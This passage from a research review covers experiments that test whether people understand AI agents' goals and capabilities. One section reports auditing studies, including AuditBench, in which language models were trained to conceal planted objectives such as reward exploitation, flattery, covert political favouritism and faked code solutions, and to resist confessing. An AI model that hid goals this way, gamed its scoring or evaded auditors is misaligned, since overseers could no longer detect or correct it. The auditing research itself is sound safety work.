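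Researchers can read too much into behaviour as well. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims were backed by any further experiment. One of the other 43 was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could disprove this.

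Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim should state what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned and what it will do as a result. They put a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which players bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, into this form. The claim was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. If so, the highlighting should have followed when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways. Instead, it became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was. This makes the map poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still do so, since the experiment measured the highlighting and not where the ball went.

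In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the score display almost all the time. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the highlighting stayed much the same. The maps therefore could not show how the agent was using the score. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

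Experimenters can test how far people rely on assuming that agents have human intentions by including a group that gets no explanations, as Gyevnar and Towers recommend for any study. They can also include agents with goals that no human player would have. Participants who assume that every agent plays sensibly will misjudge these agents.

### Choosing what to measure

Gyevnar and Towers compare several measures that don't depend on people's opinions of an explanation. The first five are mainly for finding faults in an agent, and the last two are for people who work alongside one:

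| Measure | What people do | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict one or more of the agent's next actions | Easy to check, and suits most environments | Can be easy to guess; says little about long episodes; awkward with many possible actions |
| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to score, and still works if the environment varies | Needs a reward function and a trained agent for each goal |
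| Sub-goal | Say what the agent will try to achieve next | Says more about long episodes | Sub-goals have no agreed definition |
| Counterfactual policy | Find a change to the state that would alter the agent's action | Easy to check, and suits most environments | The smallest such change takes a lot of computation to find |
| Time taken | Answer questions while a timer runs | Easy to measure | Very noisy |
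| Task completion | Work on a task with the agent | Generally easy to measure | Teams can succeed without an explanation |
| Conflict | Work alongside the agent while researchers count clashes | Reflects a practical problem | Hard to measure |

Sub-goals look like a good compromise between a single step and a whole episode. In the soldier's game, a sub-goal might be to cross the nearest bridge. An explanation can also mention the next action or the overall goal without giving the answer away. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand. Their labels could contain the same human assumptions the test is meant to detect. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to open chests in a maze where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last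 chest, although it didn't need half of them. An observer would naturally label "collect a key" as a step towards opening a chest, but for this agent collecting keys had become more like a goal of its own.

The time people take to answer is most useful for comparing explanations that lead to similar accuracy. Time alone is ambiguous, because people may answer quickly if they understood the explanation or if they gave up. In the Ms. Pac-Man goal study, people who took longer overall were only somewhat more accurate (r = .325).

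The two teamwork measures show whether an explanation is useful, but not necessarily whether people understand the agent. If the soldier announces that it is about to cross the bridge, a person controlling the villager can move closer and the team may score more points, even if the person doesn't know why the soldier is crossing.

Each measure misses something, so it makes sense to combine them. In CoinRun, someone who says the agent's goal is to go right and also predicts that it will run past a coin has shown much better understanding than someone who gets only one of these correct.

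Some researchers still rely on ratings. Qian and colleagues' study includes a "trust calibration" task, in which people rate their trust in an agent's decisions from 1 to 5. Trust ratings like these can't show whether people's trust is calibrated. The researchers could instead have asked people for the probability that the agent would survive the next minute of the game, then let it play on to check their answers.

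## Testing whether people can identify an agent's objective

If an agent's single actions reveal little about it, experimenters can ask people what the agent is trying to achieve over a whole episode. Towers and colleagues call this test goal identification. It works as follows:

1. Choose one environment and write several reward functions for it, each of which should lead to visibly different behaviour.
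2. Train a separate agent on each reward function.
3. Choose some states, and generate an explanation of each agent's decision in each of them.
4. Show a participant one state and one agent's explanation, with a list of all the goals in plain words.
5. Ask which goal the agent has, and score the answer against the reward function used in training.

A bank could train one credit agent to earn interest, another to avoid defaults and a third to open as many accounts as possible. A loan officer would see an explanation of why one of them raised a customer's limit, and say which of the three agents made the decision.

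### Four ways to play Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained four agents:

- Eat Dots earned 1 point for each dot.
- Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts earned 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive.
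- Lose a Life lost half a point for every time step it stayed alive, so its best plan was to die quickly.

No sensible player has the last of these goals. The researchers included it to see whether people could recognise behaviour that looks irrational.

They compared four kinds of explanation. One was a video from the agent's training that began in a similar situation and showed what the agent did next. Another was a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two were a sentence describing the agent's next action and a saliency map. (Towers had helped to develop all of these except the saliency map.)

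One hundred people recruited online answered 16 questions each, four for each kind of explanation. They also rated their confidence in each answer, and later rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The confidence columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Explanation | Right answers | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Right among those | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
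|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People who guessed would get 25% of the answers right on average. With 400 independent answers per method, their score would usually fall between 21% and 29%, so the bottom two methods did no better than guessing. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing.

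### Which goals people confused

The video worked best for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts, which people identified 69.3% of the time. They identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time, and mistook it for the one that hunted pills and ghosts about as often. The goals overlap because an agent pursuing pills and ghosts eats dots on the way.

The reward forecast succeeded mostly because its minus sign revealed the Lose a Life goal, which people identified 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

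With descriptions of the next action, people did well only on Survive (46.5%). This was partly because they favoured that answer in general, also giving it for about a third of the agents with other goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent wants to live than that it wants to die.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. The researchers suggest that people and neural networks treat different parts of the screen as important to a goal. They may be right, but this result would also have occurred about one time in three if everyone had guessed at random.

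### Confidence and ratings

People's confidence gave some indication of their accuracy only with the video, where they were right 31% of the time when "unconfident" and 60% when "very confident". With descriptions of the next action, they were "very confident" 48 times and right 21% of those times. Towers and colleagues conclude that people were often highly overconfident. A rating is not a probability, but "very confident" is hard to reconcile with a success rate below chance.

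The ratings of whole methods were no better as a guide to accuracy. People felt they understood the one-sentence descriptions almost as well as the videos, although they were 24 points less accurate with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecast worst for confidence, ease and understanding, yet their accuracy with it was the second highest.

### What the scores leave open

The study had no group without explanations. This matters less than it seems to for the still picture of the game, because the researchers used the same 20 pictures for all four agents. The picture alone therefore contained no clue to the right answer, and someone who saw nothing else would have scored 25% on average.

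The study did not compare the video explanation, a clip of the agent playing, with ordinary footage. People might have done just as well with a random clip of the same length. If so, the 53% would be evidence that watching an agent helps, but the method for choosing the clip would have added nothing. Adding a group that watches random clips could settle this.

Each person also answered only four questions per method. One lucky guess raises their score for that method by 25 percentage points, so it is hard to tell what each person understood. Since the researchers trained only one agent per goal, some of the confusions may be due to a particular agent's habits.

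Towers and colleagues list several changes they would make. They would write clearer descriptions, because some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. They would ask five or six questions per method, or show each person only three methods with ten to twelve questions per method. They would also add attention checks throughout and use better-trained agents.

Scores also depend on how similar the wrong answers on the list are to the right one, so 53% on this list is not comparable with 53% on another. A list contains only goals that the experimenter has thought of. An engineer who assumed that the CoinRun agent's objective was to reach the coin might never have offered "go right" as an option.

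### Asking what an agent cares about most

Some researchers ask about the parts of an objective instead. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed people pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants said which of the two the agent put first, or that it was indifferent, so guessing would get a third of the answers right. (Towers and colleagues describe this task as choosing the better agent, but participants judged what each agent prioritised.)

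The explanation under test was reward decomposition. An agent normally has a single estimate of the total future reward that will follow an action. With reward decomposition, it learns a separate estimate for each type of reward and adds them up:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*𝒸(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*𝒸 is the part that comes from reward type *c*. The participant sees each part as a bar. If the "change lanes" bar is the tallest, the agent expects more reward from changing lanes than from any other reward type.

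Two of the experiment's four groups saw the bars with still pictures, and the other two saw short videos without bars. Within each pair, one group saw states that a program had picked as decisive, and the other saw randomly chosen ones. The bars improved accuracy in a driving simulation (127 people) and in Ms. Pac-Man (159 people). Showing decisive states instead of random ones helped only in Ms. Pac-Man.

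One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars for decisive states identified speed as its top priority 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw bars for random states. With videos alone, the figures were 26% for decisive states and 18% for random states, which is below the guessing rate. Perhaps people saw a fast car changing lanes often and concluded that lane changes earned it the most points.

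Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers decided what each agent preferred by studying its actions and its value estimates. The bars display those same estimates, so people could largely read the answer from the chart.

This experiment also shows that "what the agent cares about most" is ambiguous. One Ms. Pac-Man agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who knew the reward function perfectly might have answered "ghosts" and been marked wrong. Experimenters therefore have to say whether they are asking which item earns the agent the most points or which it spends the most time pursuing.

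### Picking out objects and choosing an agent

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) asked people to pick the one or two objects that mattered most to each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent was rewarded for the normal score, one only for power pills and one for staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five game states and the action it chose in each. The explanations were altered pictures of these states in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently. For example, if an agent takes a detour but would take the direct route if a ghost were removed, it is probably avoiding the ghost.

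A person earned a point for naming the right object and no wrong ones. The average was 0.80 points out of 3 without explanations and 1.65 with the researchers' own method (p = .001). The average with an older method was 1.18.

This gain is less secure than the p-value suggests. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at the altered pictures for any agent, a rule that could not exclude anyone from the group without pictures. After all exclusions, that group still had 30 people, while the group with the new method had 23. If the seven people excluded were the least diligent, removing them raised the group's score.

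The explanations were also often wrong. In a separate check, the new method's pictures changed the agent's action to the stated one only 46–59% of the time, compared with 20–28% for the older method's. Yet people seem to have learned something from them. A picture that fails to change the action may still alter the right object, which was enough for this question.

The same participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Choosing well requires knowing the game as well as the agent. An aggressive agent can score far more points from blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that lives longer will score more. If this had been the only test, the explanations would have appeared useless.

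People who saw the older method's pictures were also less satisfied than those who saw no explanation (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5), and the new method did not raise satisfaction either.

### Describing the agent in one's own words

People who answer in their own words can mention things the experimenter has not thought of. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a strategy game in which an agent controlled a tank and chose one of four objects to attack. The participants were 124 students who had never taken an AI course. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. After 14 decisions, the students described how the agent worked.

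The journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), describes how the answers were scored. An answer received 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. Answers gained a little for finer points and lost a little for misconceptions. Two researchers separately scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on about 90% of their codes. One of them then scored the rest.

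People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005), but people who saw only one did not. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the combination was needed, but these results do not show that the combination was better than either explanation alone. The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was significant (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = .086).

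The most interesting answers came from eight people who noticed a fault in the agent, all of whom had seen the reward bars. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly targets even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. A multiple-choice question could have captured this observation only if the researchers had already known about the fault.

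Free-text answers have their own bias, because people may not write down everything they know. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which the researchers had introduced as predictions of the agent's future score. Some of the people who didn't mention it may have thought it too obvious to write down.

Better descriptions did not always come with better predictions. Before each explanation, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues also found that reward bars made the task more mentally demanding.

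### Reconstructing the reward function

Researchers can also test how much of the reward function people can work out for themselves. This matters in practice because, according to *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), people can teach a robot what they want faster if they can see what it has misunderstood.

These studies usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for every step, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. People know the features and have to infer the weights from the robot's routes.

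Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. If it is maximising its reward, crossing the mud must cost at least as much as two steps. Next, two patches make the detour four steps long, and the robot drives through. Crossing must therefore cost no more than four steps. In general, each route rules out any weights under which another route would have scored higher:

**w** · (features of the route taken − features of the alternative) ≥ 0

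Here **w** is the list of weights. After seeing these two routes, an ideal observer knows that the penalty for crossing mud is equivalent to between two and four steps. The true figure is three.

Real people consider only a few alternatives. Lee and colleagues therefore chose routes that would surprise someone who had seen the earlier ones, then asked people to predict the robot's route in new places. Compared with a standard way of choosing routes, this method improved predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones, so an average over all tests could have hidden both effects.

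A simpler approach is to show people the reward function. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that this worked well for both simple and complicated rewards. However, people understood rewards less well when they had more features, and found them more tiring. Grouping related features was the best of the indirect methods, and made complicated rewards take less effort to understand.

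But someone can know a reward function without knowing what behaviour it will produce. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose the reward functions that would lead to better behaviour. When they saw only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function matched the desired behaviour, the average rose to 93%.

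Tests of the two kinds of knowledge can therefore give different results. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) simplified reward functions by grouping features, and measured how much accuracy each simplification lost. They tested people on the reward's features and, separately, on the behaviour it favours. In a navigation task, people scored worse on both tests when the simplification lost more accuracy. In a task about collecting coloured samples, they scored worse only on the test about features. The researchers suspect that the pictures in the colour task were too complicated. A study that uses only one of these tests should limit its claims to the kind of knowledge it tested.

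### Finding an objective hidden in a language model

Auditing games apply the same design to language models. Researchers train a model to have a particular objective and to conceal it, then ask investigators to find out what it is. As in goal identification, the researchers know the answer because they chose the objective, but the investigators get no list of options.

In a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, four teams of people investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The same teams could not repeat the test, because they then knew the answer.

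Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that can start afresh as often as needed. They could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to stick to an early idea. When another program pooled the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%. The training-data search and the internal tools were essential. But Anthropic had developed the investigators on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

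Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, including flattery, secretly favouring Russia's interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

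| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with another AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

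The honesty adjustment did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder showed internal patterns related to the format of programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model faked its solutions. In other cases, an indirect clue was enough. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

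The training method mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

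### What a planted objective can stand for

Planted objectives are good for comparing tools, because researchers know the answer and can repeat the test. They cannot show how often those tools would find an objective that a model had developed by itself. The gap between 22% and 51% came from how researchers had trained the models, and nobody knows which training method produces models most like those that develop an objective by themselves.

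Planted objectives could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. Planted objectives could also be harder to find, because the researchers trained these models to resist questioning and a natural fault may not be concealed. Many of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals. For example, a model that becomes increasingly cheerful during a conversation is not obviously pursuing anything.

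Scoring is also less clear-cut than in Ms. Pac-Man. Llama had quirks before the researchers planted any, so an investigator may find a real problem and be marked wrong. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, especially for common faults such as flattery, which an investigator might list without having spoken to the model. Testing a group with no access to the model would show how often people succeed by guessing alone.

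All 56 models had something planted in them, so the overall success rates don't measure false alarms. An investigator that reported something in every model would lose no points for doing so. Someone auditing a real model does not know whether there is anything to find, and has to judge how likely a suspicion is to be true. Testing that judgement would require including models with nothing planted in them and asking investigators for a probability instead of ten guesses.

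## Testing whether people know what an agent can and cannot do

A bank may be certain that its credit agent is trying to earn interest without knowing how well it would perform in a recession. A judgement of capability is a forecast of success or failure in stated conditions, for example that the agent has a 30% chance of losing money in a year when unemployment doubles. The conditions must be stated because nobody can check a claim that an agent is "good at lending" without them.

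Capability and objective can vary separately. A bank that wants to earn interest could end up with any of four agents:

| | Pursues its goal well | Pursues its goal badly |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal: earn interest | Lends to people who repay | Misjudges who will repay, and loses money |
| Another goal: open as many accounts as possible | Opens thousands of accounts, and loses money on many of them | Puts applicants off, and opens few accounts |

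Someone could correctly forecast that an agent will lose money without knowing whether it misjudges customers or has the wrong goal, such as opening accounts. The remedies differ, since an agent that misjudges customers may need more training, while one with the wrong goal needs a different reward function. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had no trouble with the obstacles, so it too was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

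### Finding the right answer by running the agent

Experimenters test knowledge of capability in four main ways. If the agent works in a simulator, they can find the correct answer to each by running it many times:

| What people do | Correct answer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two agents | The one with the higher average on a stated measure | Run both agents many times in the same conditions |
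| Forecast success in an unseen situation | The share of runs in which the agent succeeds | Start many runs from that situation |
| Say when to take over | Whenever taking over makes failure less likely | Start many runs from that moment, some with the agent in control and some with a competent replacement |
| Find the cause of a failure | The feature whose removal prevents the failure | Repeat the run, changing one feature at a time |

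If an agent succeeds in 160 of 200 runs, its true success rate is 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. With 20 runs, the margin is about 18 points. It takes far more runs to tell which of two closely matched agents is better. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared two simulated drivers, one of which crashed about once every 700 time steps and the other about once every 640. In 10,000 steps, the first would crash about 14 times and the second about 16. An experimenter would need about a million steps from each driver to have an 80% chance of confirming which was safer.

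Causes are hard to isolate when several things change at once. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that rewinds a simulation to just before an action, simulates many alternative continuations and measures which features tend to accompany the action. If a car usually changes lanes when the vehicle ahead slows down, and rarely does otherwise, the slowing is a likely cause. Gyevnar and colleagues built the method to generate explanations, but experimenters could also use it to find the correct answers for a test. Their user study measured trust and the perceived quality of the explanations, so it can't show whether people learned what the car was able to do.

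### Choosing which moments to show

An agent can play for hours, but most people will watch only a few minutes. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore wrote a program that picks the moments in which the agent's choice matters most. It uses the agent's own value estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in state *s*:

importance of *s* = max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

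A state's importance is close to zero in an empty corridor and high next to a ghost, where the wrong move may be fatal. The program keeps five clips of 40 steps each from 50 games, built around the most important states. Because these clips can all look alike, a second version compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen, and replaces the chosen state only if the new one is more important.

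To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, and the higher-scoring agent in each pair counted as the better one. Forty people watched clips of pairs of agents and chose one from each pair to play for them, earning 10 cents for each right choice. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 78% of the time with selected ones.

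Clips from the start of the game did much worse than either of the other two. They were most misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early on. People who watch an agent from the start until they run out of time may misjudge it for the same reason.

A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage of selected clips over random ones. The more varied selection helped further only in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. People chose better with the original selected clips than with random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realise what a short summary has left out.

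Both experiments used the same three agents in one game. Choosing between agents also requires less knowledge than forecasting, because a person can tell which of two agents is better without knowing how often either fails.

Selected clips can even point to the wrong agent. Suppose two delivery robots face a critical moment on one trip in 20:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on trips with a critical moment | 90% | 60% |
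| Success on ordinary trips | 95% | 99% |
| Success on all trips | 94.8% | 97.1% |

A summary of critical moments makes agent A look far better than agent B, but B completes more trips. A could still be the right choice if failures at critical moments do more damage, so the experimenter has to define "better". Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

### Critical states and taking over

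Huang and colleagues also looked for decisive moments, but compared the best action with the average one:

max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose the four possible actions are worth 10, 10, 10 and 0 in one state, and 10, 0, 0 and 0 in another. The HIGHLIGHTS formula gives both states an importance of 10. The average-based formula gives 2.5 and 7.5, because a random action is much more likely to be a bad one in the second state. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its average-based score exceeds a chosen threshold. For agents trained to act randomly whenever the choice hardly matters, they suggest looking instead for states where the agent nearly always picks the same few actions.

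In their first study, 72 people in six groups judged an agent that played Pong, a table tennis video game. One group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. The other groups saw sets of states that the agent supposedly treated as critical. The researchers had put these sets together by hand, with at most one error in each. Everyone then said whether they would take over from the agent in each of six situations.

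People reacted strongly when they saw the agent make a wrong move. They trusted it less and were more likely to take over in two of the situations. They reacted much less when the set left out a critical state, although such an omission suggests that the agent doesn't recognise a danger. The difference was not significant, but with about 12 people per group the study could detect only large effects. People also took over when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who had seen the agent handle similar situations correctly still wanted control in a critical one.

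The second study used the two simulated drivers. Each of the sixty participants saw both drivers either in a one-minute recording, in random states or in ten critical states. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse driver than from the better one (p = .001). They also trusted the worse driver less, but that difference was not significant.

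This result shows that people were warier of the worse driver, but it doesn't show that they would take over at the right moments. The worse driver failed in some simple situations, including two in the test, but the analysis combined answers from all seven critical test situations. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either driver, which is a drawback when the driver is about to crash. Scoring each situation separately against the results of many runs would show whether people had learned when to take over.

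### Finding the cause of a failure

Some experimenters plant a fault and ask people to find it. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people watched a normal agent and one with a supposed sensor malfunction. They said which was faulty and how, then answered again after seeing explanations. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) measured the share of abnormal decisions that people found and the share of their reports that were wrong. The second measure is needed because someone who reported every decision would find all the abnormal ones. The researchers also changed the decisions people had reported and checked whether the agent then performed better.

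Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people why a robot in a simple video game had failed to make coffee. The researchers had trained the robot in a world that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed one object. Everyone saw a video of the failure and four still pictures. Thirty-seven of them also saw a generated picture beside each still, showing what the world would have had to look like for the robot to act correctly.

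These pictures came from a world model, which ordinarily predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second one to work backwards from the desired next state to the state that should have come before it.

Participants picked one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

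| What the researchers did | Right with generated pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a needed object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a needed object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All the differences were significant, and the pictures did not make people slower. The first row is the most revealing, because only one of the 33 people without the pictures worked out that the robot had come to depend on something irrelevant to its task. People naturally look for causes among the things the task requires.

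But the robot had learned only one version of its world, so the generated pictures probably resembled the original layout. People could then find the cause of a failure by comparing two pictures. Comparison with a group that saw a plain image of the original layout would show how much the world model added. Singh and colleagues hope users could control a robot by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, though they had watched the robot fail four times.

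### Letting people ask for evidence

A fixed set of clips may not include the one that would test a person's theory about an agent. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) let people search recordings of a simulated car by describing how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. In a first study, 40 laypeople learned to match these searches with clips and descriptions. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions, where guessing would have given 25%.

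In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a planted trigger. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used the search tool and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Final answers earned 3 points for the exact trigger, 1 for a partly right answer and 0 otherwise. The search group averaged 1.88 points and the clip group 1.4.

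Four of the eight searchers named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five people who watched clips. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in the searchers' favour would occur by chance about one time in three, so the way people worked is more informative than the scores. Four of the five in the clip group had the exact trigger among their first ideas, but three of them rejected it for a vaguer answer. The clip group had no way to look for a counterexample, and the clips often showed the moments before a crash without the event that caused it. Six of the eight searchers revised their first idea, and four of those six improved their score.

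Searching has a limit too, because the tool can only find recorded situations. To learn how the agent would handle a new one, a person needs a simulator.

### What a team of agents can do

One robot's ability may depend on what the others are doing. Suppose two rescue robots both go to a fire in 30% of runs, only the first goes in 40%, and only the second goes in the remaining 30%. The most common outcome is that the first goes alone. But someone who reads separate summaries, which report that the first robot goes 70% of the time and the second 60%, could conclude that both usually go.

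*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) compared such separate summaries with a joint one, which showed which agents did each task and which tasks had to come first. Twenty people used both kinds to answer questions such as whether a certain robot could complete a certain task. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the joint summary and 3.1 with the separate ones (p ≤ .01). They rated the two kinds almost the same, even though they already knew their scores.

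In another study, 21 people read answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't and what they do next. For the "why not" questions, people saw an explanation of one failure and then made a prediction about a second map, which directly tests whether they can forecast what the robots can do. The new explanations separated conditions that *must* hold from those that *may* need to. They improved scores by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations, depending on the type of question, which is unusually large for this field. However, the comparison explanations left out the uncertain conditions altogether, so people who read them may have lacked information they needed to answer the questions.

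### From one right answer to the next

People also have to judge what language models can do, usually after seeing only a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model's successes may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from it than from the weaker model, which they use only for arithmetic.

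To study such inferences, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. People then saw how a model had answered a different question, and forecast again. The study collected 18,972 pairs of forecasts, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their forecast. A statistical model trained on the data predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Researchers could test an explanation in the same way, by showing it between the two forecasts.

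Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models, all now old. For a belief *b* that the model will be right, and an outcome *y* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

*y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

A larger α puts more weight on mistakes. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the small model Alpaca lowest (0.466). With α at 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392).

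The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. But they rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a model gains little from making fewer mistakes. When mistakes are penalised most heavily, the score mainly reflects how confident people are that the model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model, so GPT-4's errors were about as hard to foresee as Alpaca's. A user might still suffer less harm from GPT-4 because it makes fewer errors.

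People forecast an AI's performance badly partly because they expect it to fail at the tasks they find hard themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people used human difficulty to predict an AI's success on maths questions, although the two were unrelated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. An explanation that describes only a system's overall ability could reinforce this mistake.

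Researchers can also ask people to forecast how much an AI will help them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI assistance to save them 68.5 seconds per task. The researchers checked such forecasts by timing other people with and without AI, and found that people misjudged the time saved in all four types of task, whether easy or hard.

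## Using language models in place of human participants

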